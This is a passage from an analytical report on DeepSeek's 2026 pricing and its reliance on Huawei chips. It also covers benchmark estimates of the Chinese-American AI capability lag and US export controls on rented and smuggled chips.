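Huawei's chips were in short supply, though. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned it could serve only a limited amount of Pro until Huawei's new supernodes shipped at scale in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall considerably after that.

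The price went down early, then up, and then DeepSeek replaced the model. The table gives the cost of a million output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4-Pro | $3.48 |
| By 23 May | V4-Pro | $0.87 |
| 17 August | V4-Pro | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 at other times |
| 14 September | V4.1-Flash, in place of V4-Pro | $1.20 at peak hours, $0.60 at other times |

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* gives a launch price of $0.28 for Flash, compared with $25 to $30 for American rivals.

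In May DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on Pro permanent, but did not tell Reuters whether a larger supply of Ascend 950s was the reason. The cut is surprising for a company short of chips, and it came after some cloud providers had raised their prices by up to 463 percent, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. One possible explanation is the large delivery of chips that Liang said DeepSeek had received that spring. DeepSeek may also have accepted low margins to win customers.

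The "permanent" prices lasted less than three months. On 13 August DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro and announced price increases of 50 to 1,100 percent across its V4 models, Chen and Woo reported. The largest increase was for text that the model has already processed and stored, which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens at peak hours, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Peak hours were 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m., Beijing time. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*.

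Charging double at busy times suggests that DeepSeek had enough chips at night but too few during the day. At those times V4-Pro now cost more than it had at launch, although DeepSeek had expected new Huawei hardware to make it cheaper in that same half-year. Either the supernodes arrived more slowly than planned or demand grew faster than they arrived. DeepSeek may also have wanted more profit after taking outside investors' money. Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that Tencent's cloud business also raised prices twice that year and Zhipu three times.

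### V4.1-Flash, a cheaper replacement

A new model, V4.1-Flash, finally brought the price down. DeepSeek (2026) released it on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion in both cases. Its cache takes up a quarter of the fast memory that the previous generation needed. DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash did better than V4-Pro on performance, speed and cost, and from 14 September it sent all requests for V4-Pro to the new model. It promised a V4.1-Pro but gave no date.

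Franzen (2026) wrote in VentureBeat on launch day that early outside tests supported the claim of good value more than any clear lead in ability. DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October, improving its reasoning, coding and performance on agent tasks, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

Excluding attention, V4.1-Flash needs a sixth of the arithmetic V4-Pro needs to read a text and a third of what it needs to write one. For serving users, that is like getting three to six times as many chips within five months of V4's preview, which no chip supplier could have offered DeepSeek. This is a strong example of efficiency making up for scarce hardware, but American labs can use such methods too, because DeepSeek published the model and a technical report. The saving did not end the shortage either, since DeepSeek kept its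 higher prices for peak hours. Customers who had chosen the original Flash for its low price also had to pay at least twice the $0.28 it cost in April.

By December DeepSeek was serving V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950s. On 1 December it published the software it uses for this, with figures from two hours of operation that day. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour.

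That is roughly $17, more than eight times the $2 rent that DeepSeek once assumed for an H800. DeepSeek chose the two hours, and revenue isn't profit. But a company that earns this much from a chip would normally add more chips until the return fell, which suggests that DeepSeek still couldn't get as many as it wanted.

### How many chips Huawei can supply

Liang has told investors that Huawei's latest systems can replace Nvidia's, but that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia GPU, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. Huawei makes up the difference by linking more chips. Graylin and colleagues write that its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link as many as 8,192 Ascend 950s. By Liang's ratio, that equals 2,048 current-generation Nvidia GPUs. China has the extra electricity this approach requires, but the extra chips are harder to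 get.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, produces the Ascend processors. It can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older equipment and more steps, which makes defects more likely. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) meet Huawei's target. Of the rest, some are defective, and others are too slow or use too much power.

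The same is true of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, without which an AI chip is nearly useless. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and worldwide demand has driven up its price, which rose more than sixfold in the six months to May 2026, according to Yicai. Huawei therefore has to avoid wasting it. According to Shan and Patel, the company sorts both dies and memory by quality and sells many versions of the 950, pairing weaker memory with weaker processors. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way.

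Suppose, hypothetically, that SMIC makes a million dies a year, 40 percent of them are usable, and each chip needs two. That is enough for 200,000 chips. If Huawei has memory for only 150,000, it can make only 150,000, which by Liang's ratio would do the work of fewer than 40,000 Nvidia GPUs. A new SMIC factory would not increase that output. If memory suppliers catch up, the dies become the limit again at 200,000. Forecasts that count only SMIC's capacity can therefore be much too high.

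Still, the controls have helped Huawei by keeping Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Huawei has gained customers it might not otherwise have won, and they help to improve its products. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of much of its low-level software. Shan and Patel call the relationship a trade, in which Huawei gets a leading lab's help in making its chips useful and DeepSeek gets computing power it "cannot buy" elsewhere. They consider Huawei's software already mature, and expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

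### The plan for V5

DeepSeek reportedly intends to make the Ascend 950 the core hardware for training V5 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). This would be the first real test of whether Huawei's chips can pretrain one of China's leading models.

The number of chips may not be the main obstacle. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, so by Liang's ratio an Ascend 950 has a peak of about 560 trillion. At the 34 percent utilization that the Shenzhen engineers reached, one SuperPoD of 8,192 chips could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about ten weeks. V4-Pro needed three times as much compute as V3. If V5 needs three times as much as V4-Pro, DeepSeek would need about 25,000 chips to pretrain it in the same time.

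But those chips would have to work together for ten weeks at a scale far beyond a 384-chip supernode, which is where DeepSeek ran into stability and software failures in 2025. DeepSeek would also have to divert them from inference or find as many additional chips, when it already charges customers extra at busy times.

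## How far Chinese models trailed, 2024 to autumn 2026

DeepSeek's peak-hour prices and its growing reliance on Huawei show how a shortage of chips has hurt the company, but they don't measure how far its models' capabilities fell behind.

### Counting the months

A single benchmark can't track models for two years, because weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100 percent. Ho and colleagues therefore combined about 40 benchmarks. Their statistical method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve, choosing the values that best reproduce the real scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

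The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single number hides uneven abilities, since a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score.

Take DeepSeek's R1, which came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.3 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI had released o1-preview (135.2) and o1-mini (136.4) on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 (142.3) on 17 December. There are two ways to count:

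- Looking back from R1, the first American model at least as good was o1, 34 days earlier.
- Counting forward from o1-preview and o1-mini, it took 130 days until a Chinese model passed them. It took 220 days for o1, which no Chinese model passed until Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025.

Looking back from a Chinese model to the first American model that matched it tends to understate the lag, because the American model is usually better. Counting forward from an American model to the first Chinese model that matched it tends to overstate the lag. If American capability had risen in a straight line from September to December, it would have reached R1's level at the end of October, for a lag of 82 days.

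According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The minimum suggests that Epoch AI counts forward from a US model's release until a Chinese model matches it.

The scores are also uncertain, with a plausible range for R1 of 135.2 to 141.2. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, R1's six-point range equals about five months of progress, so small differences between lags mean little.

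### From V2 to the spring of 2026

For each of six Chinese models, the table lists the first American model to reach the same level. The last column shows how far each Chinese model trailed the best American model publicly available on the day of its release.

| Release | Chinese model | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
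| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | o4-mini, April 2025 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.1 |

The scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and its American rivals come from a later version of the index. In that version, Epoch AI gives V3.2 almost two points more, which cuts its gap to 7.0 points but leaves its lag unchanged.

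DeepSeek's V2 was nearly 14 months behind GPT-4, but it was less than two points behind the best American model because American models had barely improved in the meantime. V3.2's lag was about half as long as V2's, but its gap in points was several times as large. A lag in months therefore depends on how fast the leading models are improving as well as on how good the trailing model is.

The lag fell most steeply before V3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was already no more than four months behind in September 2024, though its score is especially uncertain. R1 then cut the lag to the lowest in the table. After July 2025 the best Chinese score stayed at about 145 for the rest of the year, while the best American score rose from 148.8 to 154.0.

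### V4: two months behind, or eight?

DeepSeek's engineers estimated that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They considered V4 comparable in reasoning and agentic tasks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in November or December 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). But on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4-Pro looked as good as models only two months old.

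CAISI uses a simpler relative of Epoch AI's method. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))),

where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts capability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460 points between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 mean 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time.

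The individual results, in percent, show where that gap comes from:

| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
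| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4-Pro is level with the other two models in mathematics, where all three score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. It is far behind on the last two tests, whose tasks are not public. Developers can't train on tasks they haven't seen, so these tests are probably the best guide to general ability. But there are only two of them, and V4-Pro might have trailed by less on a different pair.

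CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, and the department's political leaders like CAISI's findings. In its first evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's V3.1 behind the best American model on almost every benchmark, and the accompanying release quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI did take some precautions with V4, committing to its benchmarks in advance and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

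The ECI can support a shorter or longer estimate of the gap, depending on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4, was five months behind the first US model with an equal score. But K2.6 and another Chinese model released the same day were the first Chinese models to pass GPT-5, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

### Summer and autumn 2026

Chinese labs then released stronger models in quick succession. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two much newer Claude models, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6.

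Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it third, just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, in a report quoted by Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought K3 was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. He also expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

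Government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

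Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest recent lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

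| Date | Model | Source and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months (7 points) |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own paper | 3 to 6 months |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | CAISI, five fields | 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, ECI | 4 months (8 points) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
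| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka, Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, Artificial Analysis index | 2 months |

The October estimate for hacking is from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Most of these rows can't be compared with one another. The lags of three or four months on the ECI and two or three on Raschka's index are for open-weight models, whereas Epoch AI's seven-month average covers all Chinese models. This difference matters less than the choice of index, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Raschka gives R1 a lag of 130 days, counted from the release of o1-preview, but the same rule applied to the ECI gives 34 days. Even within one source, a lag in months and a gap in points can be inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the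 eight-point gap that Epoch AI found in early 2026 would take almost seven months to close, not four. The best American score rises in jumps, so the first model to pass a Chinese score often passes it by several points.

A fair comparison uses the same index, counting rule and field throughout. CAISI's two overall results for 2026 and Raschka's figures roughly meet that standard.

A percentage gap is even harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On a test that the best models have nearly mastered, models many months apart could differ by only 3 percent.

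### DeepSeek's place among Chinese labs

DeepSeek was clearly China's leader in January 2025, when R1 scored six points higher on the ECI than Alibaba's best model. By the end of the year, it was one of several leaders. In November, CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek then had models within one ECI point of each other.

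V4 briefly put DeepSeek back in the lead, at least among the models CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2 narrowly passed it in June, and K3 moved further ahead in July. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October K3.1 Pro also beat DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash and a model from Xiaomi.

That last comparison is a little unfair, since V4.1-Flash is a small, cheap model and DeepSeek had not yet released the larger V4.1-Pro. Moonshot's model has 3 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek seems to have put low prices ahead of top scores, which a company short of chips might well do. But anyone who judged the controls in 2026 by DeepSeek alone would have overestimated how far Chinese models trailed.

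### Catching up, or swinging back and forth?

Raschka's three Chinese examples trailed by 130 days (R1), 95 days (K3) and 64 days (K3.1 Pro), but the lag did not shrink steadily. R1 and K3 are 18 months apart, and the ECI shows the lag rising and falling in between. All three figures also measure the lag on release day, when it is smallest. If three months pass before another Chinese model beats K3.1 Pro, the lag will have grown from two months to five.

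Estimates of the lag in hacking ability have changed less. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Barry's October estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of the newer range.

The evidence best fits a large fall in Chinese models' lag in 2024, followed by swings between about one and eight months. The lag has shrunk since December 2025, which could be the start of a lasting catch-up, but two strong models from one company are not enough to establish that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at five ECI points on 1 September and said it "resets every release cycle".

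The lag shows no sign of growing steadily, which is a problem for defenders of the controls. In the simple lag model, a compute gap that doubled every year would add at least 2.6 months to the lag each year. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI data on chip imports summarized by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Under the same model, that sevenfold gap should produce a lag of 7 to 13 months. Most recent estimates are shorter. Either Chinese labs have access to more compute than arrived in China, or something other than compute is helping them.

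The chips used for the best models support the first explanation. DePue's team found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in models including Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. The lab that achieved the shortest lag of 2026 therefore probably did not rely only on permitted hardware.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on Chinese-made processors. The model performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, about five months earlier, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). If Meituan's claim about its chips is true, controls on Nvidia's chips can't by themselves keep a Chinese lab much more than half a year behind.

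### Models that are not for sale

All these lags compare released models. Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the general public because it was so good at hacking, and RANE points out that the July 2026 rankings leave it out. That omission hides a large American lead in hacking. In CAISI's tests, Mythos earned 57 percent of the available points for building software exploits, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. The omission makes little difference for rewriting software, where Mythos scored 80 percent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

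If American labs hold their models back for four months before release and Chinese labs for one, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either group waits. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

### A high score and millions of users

A benchmark result shows that a model can do a task, but not how much computing power the model needs or how many people its developer can serve. Mowshowitz notes that all of K3's published scores come from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol use on equivalent tests. A lab with few chips can supply that much computing power for a few thousand test questions but not for all its customers.

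Chinese models are nevertheless very popular. Gordon reports that in one week in July they handled 57 percent of the tokens that American companies used on the marketplace OpenRouter. A million output tokens cost $15 with K3 and $50 with Fable.

Chinese models can be popular even if Chinese labs are short of chips, because anyone can run an open-weight model. Airbnb told Fortune that it runs its Chinese models through American service providers. Publishing a model's parameters lets a Chinese lab reach users abroad on other companies' hardware, including chips it couldn't legally buy, but the lab gives up much of the revenue and data from serving those users itself. Chinese models can therefore trail American ones by only a short time even while Chinese companies ration their own services, as they did in the spring of 2026.

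### How much did Chinese labs copy?

Distillation from American models could shorten the lag without any improvement in efficiency. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

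Showing that a company collected another model's outputs is easier than showing how much those outputs improved its own models. The fact that V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT is weak evidence of either collection or improvement, because V3 could have learned to do so from the many ChatGPT answers posted online.

Distillation is a cheap way to improve post-training, but it is far too expensive to replace pretraining data. At Fable's $50 per million tokens, 100,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, a sixth of what DeepSeek reported for training R1. They could be very useful for post-training, where a few good examples can help a lot. At the same price, buying as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, 33 trillion, would cost $1.65 billion, about a hundred times the rental value of the chips for that run.

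This fits Mowshowitz's judgment that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and that its post-training was closer to the American level than its pretraining was. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is weak at building exploits. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so there is less to copy.

Timing limits how much of Moonshot's progress copying can explain. Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same level. That left very little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have learned from older American models, but it must have added something of its own to match a newer one. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert explains K3 as Moonshot scaling up what labs already know how to do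 with data, algorithms and training environments. He thinks R1 was different because a Chinese lab switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies.

If distillation matters a lot, a short lag is weaker evidence that Chinese labs could advance on their own. In that case, American companies could also lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts, even if the chip rules stayed the same.

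### The lag without controls

The effect of the controls is China's actual lag minus the lag it would have had without them. Only the actual lag can be measured. If Chinese models trailed by six months in 2026 but would have been three months ahead without the controls, the controls added nine months to the lag. They added nothing if limited chip supplies pushed the labs into methods that fully made up for the shortage.

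Comparing the lag before and after the controls doesn't help much, because the first rule came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and there was hardly any race in chatbots before then. The lag fell during 2024, but that doesn't show that the controls sped China up.

Companies outside China are a more useful comparison. The French company Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on the ECI, almost eight months behind the leading American models and well below R1's January score. Meta, which had far more chips than DeepSeek, released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score of 132.7. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier. But China has more AI researchers than France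 and a different mix of companies from America's, so none of these cases shows what Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips.

Changes in the rules provide only ambiguous evidence of the controls' effect. Washington began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, and the Chinese lag grew from about three months that July to more than seven in December, as one would expect if the licences had hurt. But in the same period DeepSeek lost time on Huawei's chips and American labs released several strong models. The lag shrank again in 2026, although Blackwells remained banned.

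The best reason to think the lag would have been shorter without controls is that so many Chinese developers say more chips would speed up their work, though they don't say by how many months.

A rule that affected some Chinese labs much more than others would be more informative, because the less affected labs would show roughly what the others could have done without it. The restrictions on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 might have such uneven effects, because labs differ in how much they rent abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months.

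## Rented computing abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, most Chinese labs could legally train a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as long as a foreign company owned the chips and kept them outside China. US rules restricted who could buy advanced chips and where sellers could ship them, but not who could use them over the internet. On 19 November a new rule began to restrict remote use too.

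### How the controls changed after R1

In the 22 months after R1, Washington tightened and loosened its chip policy several times, and Beijing decided for itself which American chips to let in.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Smaller |
| July 2025 | Washington promises to grant H20 licences | Larger |
| January 2026 | Washington agrees to consider licences for the H200 | Larger |
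| By November 2026 | Beijing withholds approval for about 600,000 H200s; Nvidia stops shipping them | Smaller |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts rented computing abroad | Smaller |

The H20 ban lasted only three months. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, which also helped domestic chipmakers.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and the Council on Foreign Relations called it far better for training than any other chip then available in China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied licenses for such chips by default. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that BIS then began reviewing applications case by case, with a 25 percent tariff on approved sales.

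The conditions were strict on paper. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to show that they would send China no more than half as much processing performance as they shipped to American customers. The Federal Register text also required an outside laboratory to test every shipment, and applicants had to list any remote users in China and seven other places. Meanwhile, Congress was discussing a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this combination "mixed signals".

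China's government also had to approve the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the company would restart H200 production for Chinese customers because it had approval from China's regulators, according to IFP. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that by early November Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia later confirmed that it had stopped shipping the chip to China, although it held some US licences.

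Those 600,000 chips can do as much arithmetic as 600,000 H100s, which is 13 percent of all the computing power that IFP estimated Chinese companies could use in 2026. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the US government had presumably approved the chips already. The Chinese government's own policy therefore caused part of China's chip shortage that autumn.

### Renting chips legally

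BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company access to chips that nobody could legally have shipped to that company.

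The 2023 rule did restrict owning chips abroad, because it also covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Trump administration created some doubt about whether this licence requirement still applied in May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries without the required licences. In guidance published on 31 May 2026, BIS said the 2023 requirement had applied all along (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

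Renting became a major source of computing power for Chinese companies. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supplied roughly 30 percent of that power. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), summarizing the South China Morning Post, reports IFP estimates that imply a lower share for 2026 but rapid growth. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100-equivalents.

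| Source of compute | 2026 | 2027 (projected before the new rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Inside China | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Rented share | 22 percent | 32 percent |

IFP expected rentals to supply over 40 percent of the growth in 2027. It also expected American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. If all the rented chips are American designs, about half of that capacity would be abroad and the other half would be in China, either legally imported or smuggled.

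If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips in 2027 and replaced none of them, their total compute would fall by a third and the compute gap would grow by a factor of 1.47. In the simple lag model, this would add 1.5 to 2.5 months to the capability lag. The real effect on the best models could be larger, because Chinese labs had trained many of those models on rented Blackwells and used weaker chips for other work.

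Congress tried to close the gap in the rules before BIS did. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving Washington such broad power over a cross-border service. In August, after the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

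### How many chips were smuggled?

Smuggling added to the legal supply, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute at the time. The low end of the range is close to what indictments and investigative reporting have documented.

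SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power ended up in China. An H100 draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. Blackwells do more arithmetic per watt, so if many of the chips were Blackwells, their total computing capacity would exceed that of a million H100s.

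Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so a server made in Taiwan that reaches China through a third country appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so they looked at prices. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. The average rose steeply in 2026.

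Nanos and colleagues call the public figures "infallible", which is too strong. Prices can suggest that a server contains AI chips, but not which ones or whether the sale was legal. Servers with eight H200s, which Washington could license from January 2026, are also very expensive. The public data also account for only part of the total. Nanos and colleagues derive a value of at least $11 billion for 2026, or about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. Those chips would need less than half a gigawatt. The remaining chips must have arrived in earlier years or been estimated from SemiAnalysis's private sources.

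Still, the two estimates are similar. Epoch AI started from court cases and press reports, and SemiAnalysis mainly from supply-chain data, so the estimates support each other to some extent. Even Epoch AI's lowest figure is 14 times the roughly 20,000 chips that Liang attributed to DeepSeek. For China as a whole, smuggling therefore matters far more than the dispute over which chips DeepSeek had.

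### Estimates of the compute gap

Published estimates of the compute gap between the two countries range from about 2 to over 100, mostly because they compare different things.

| Source | US-China ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, end of 2026 | 2.3 | Electrical capacity of all data centers |
| Rhodium Group, 2027 | 6 | Chips in the United States and all compute available to Chinese companies |
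| Epoch AI, since 2022 | 7 | AI computing power delivered to each country |
| IFP, October 2026 | 16 | Compute for training AI |
| IFP, 2026 | 31 | New compute if the United States exported no chips and nobody smuggled any |
| IFP, 2026 | 43 to 111 | American production of AI chips and Huawei's |

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives the lowest ratio. It counts 56 gigawatts of data centers in the United States and over 24 in China. These figures include data centers that do no AI work, but they show that China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. The highest ratio comes from production estimates cited by the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Those estimates leave out all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

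The estimates are also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for monitoring cloud providers partly because its own estimate varies so widely.

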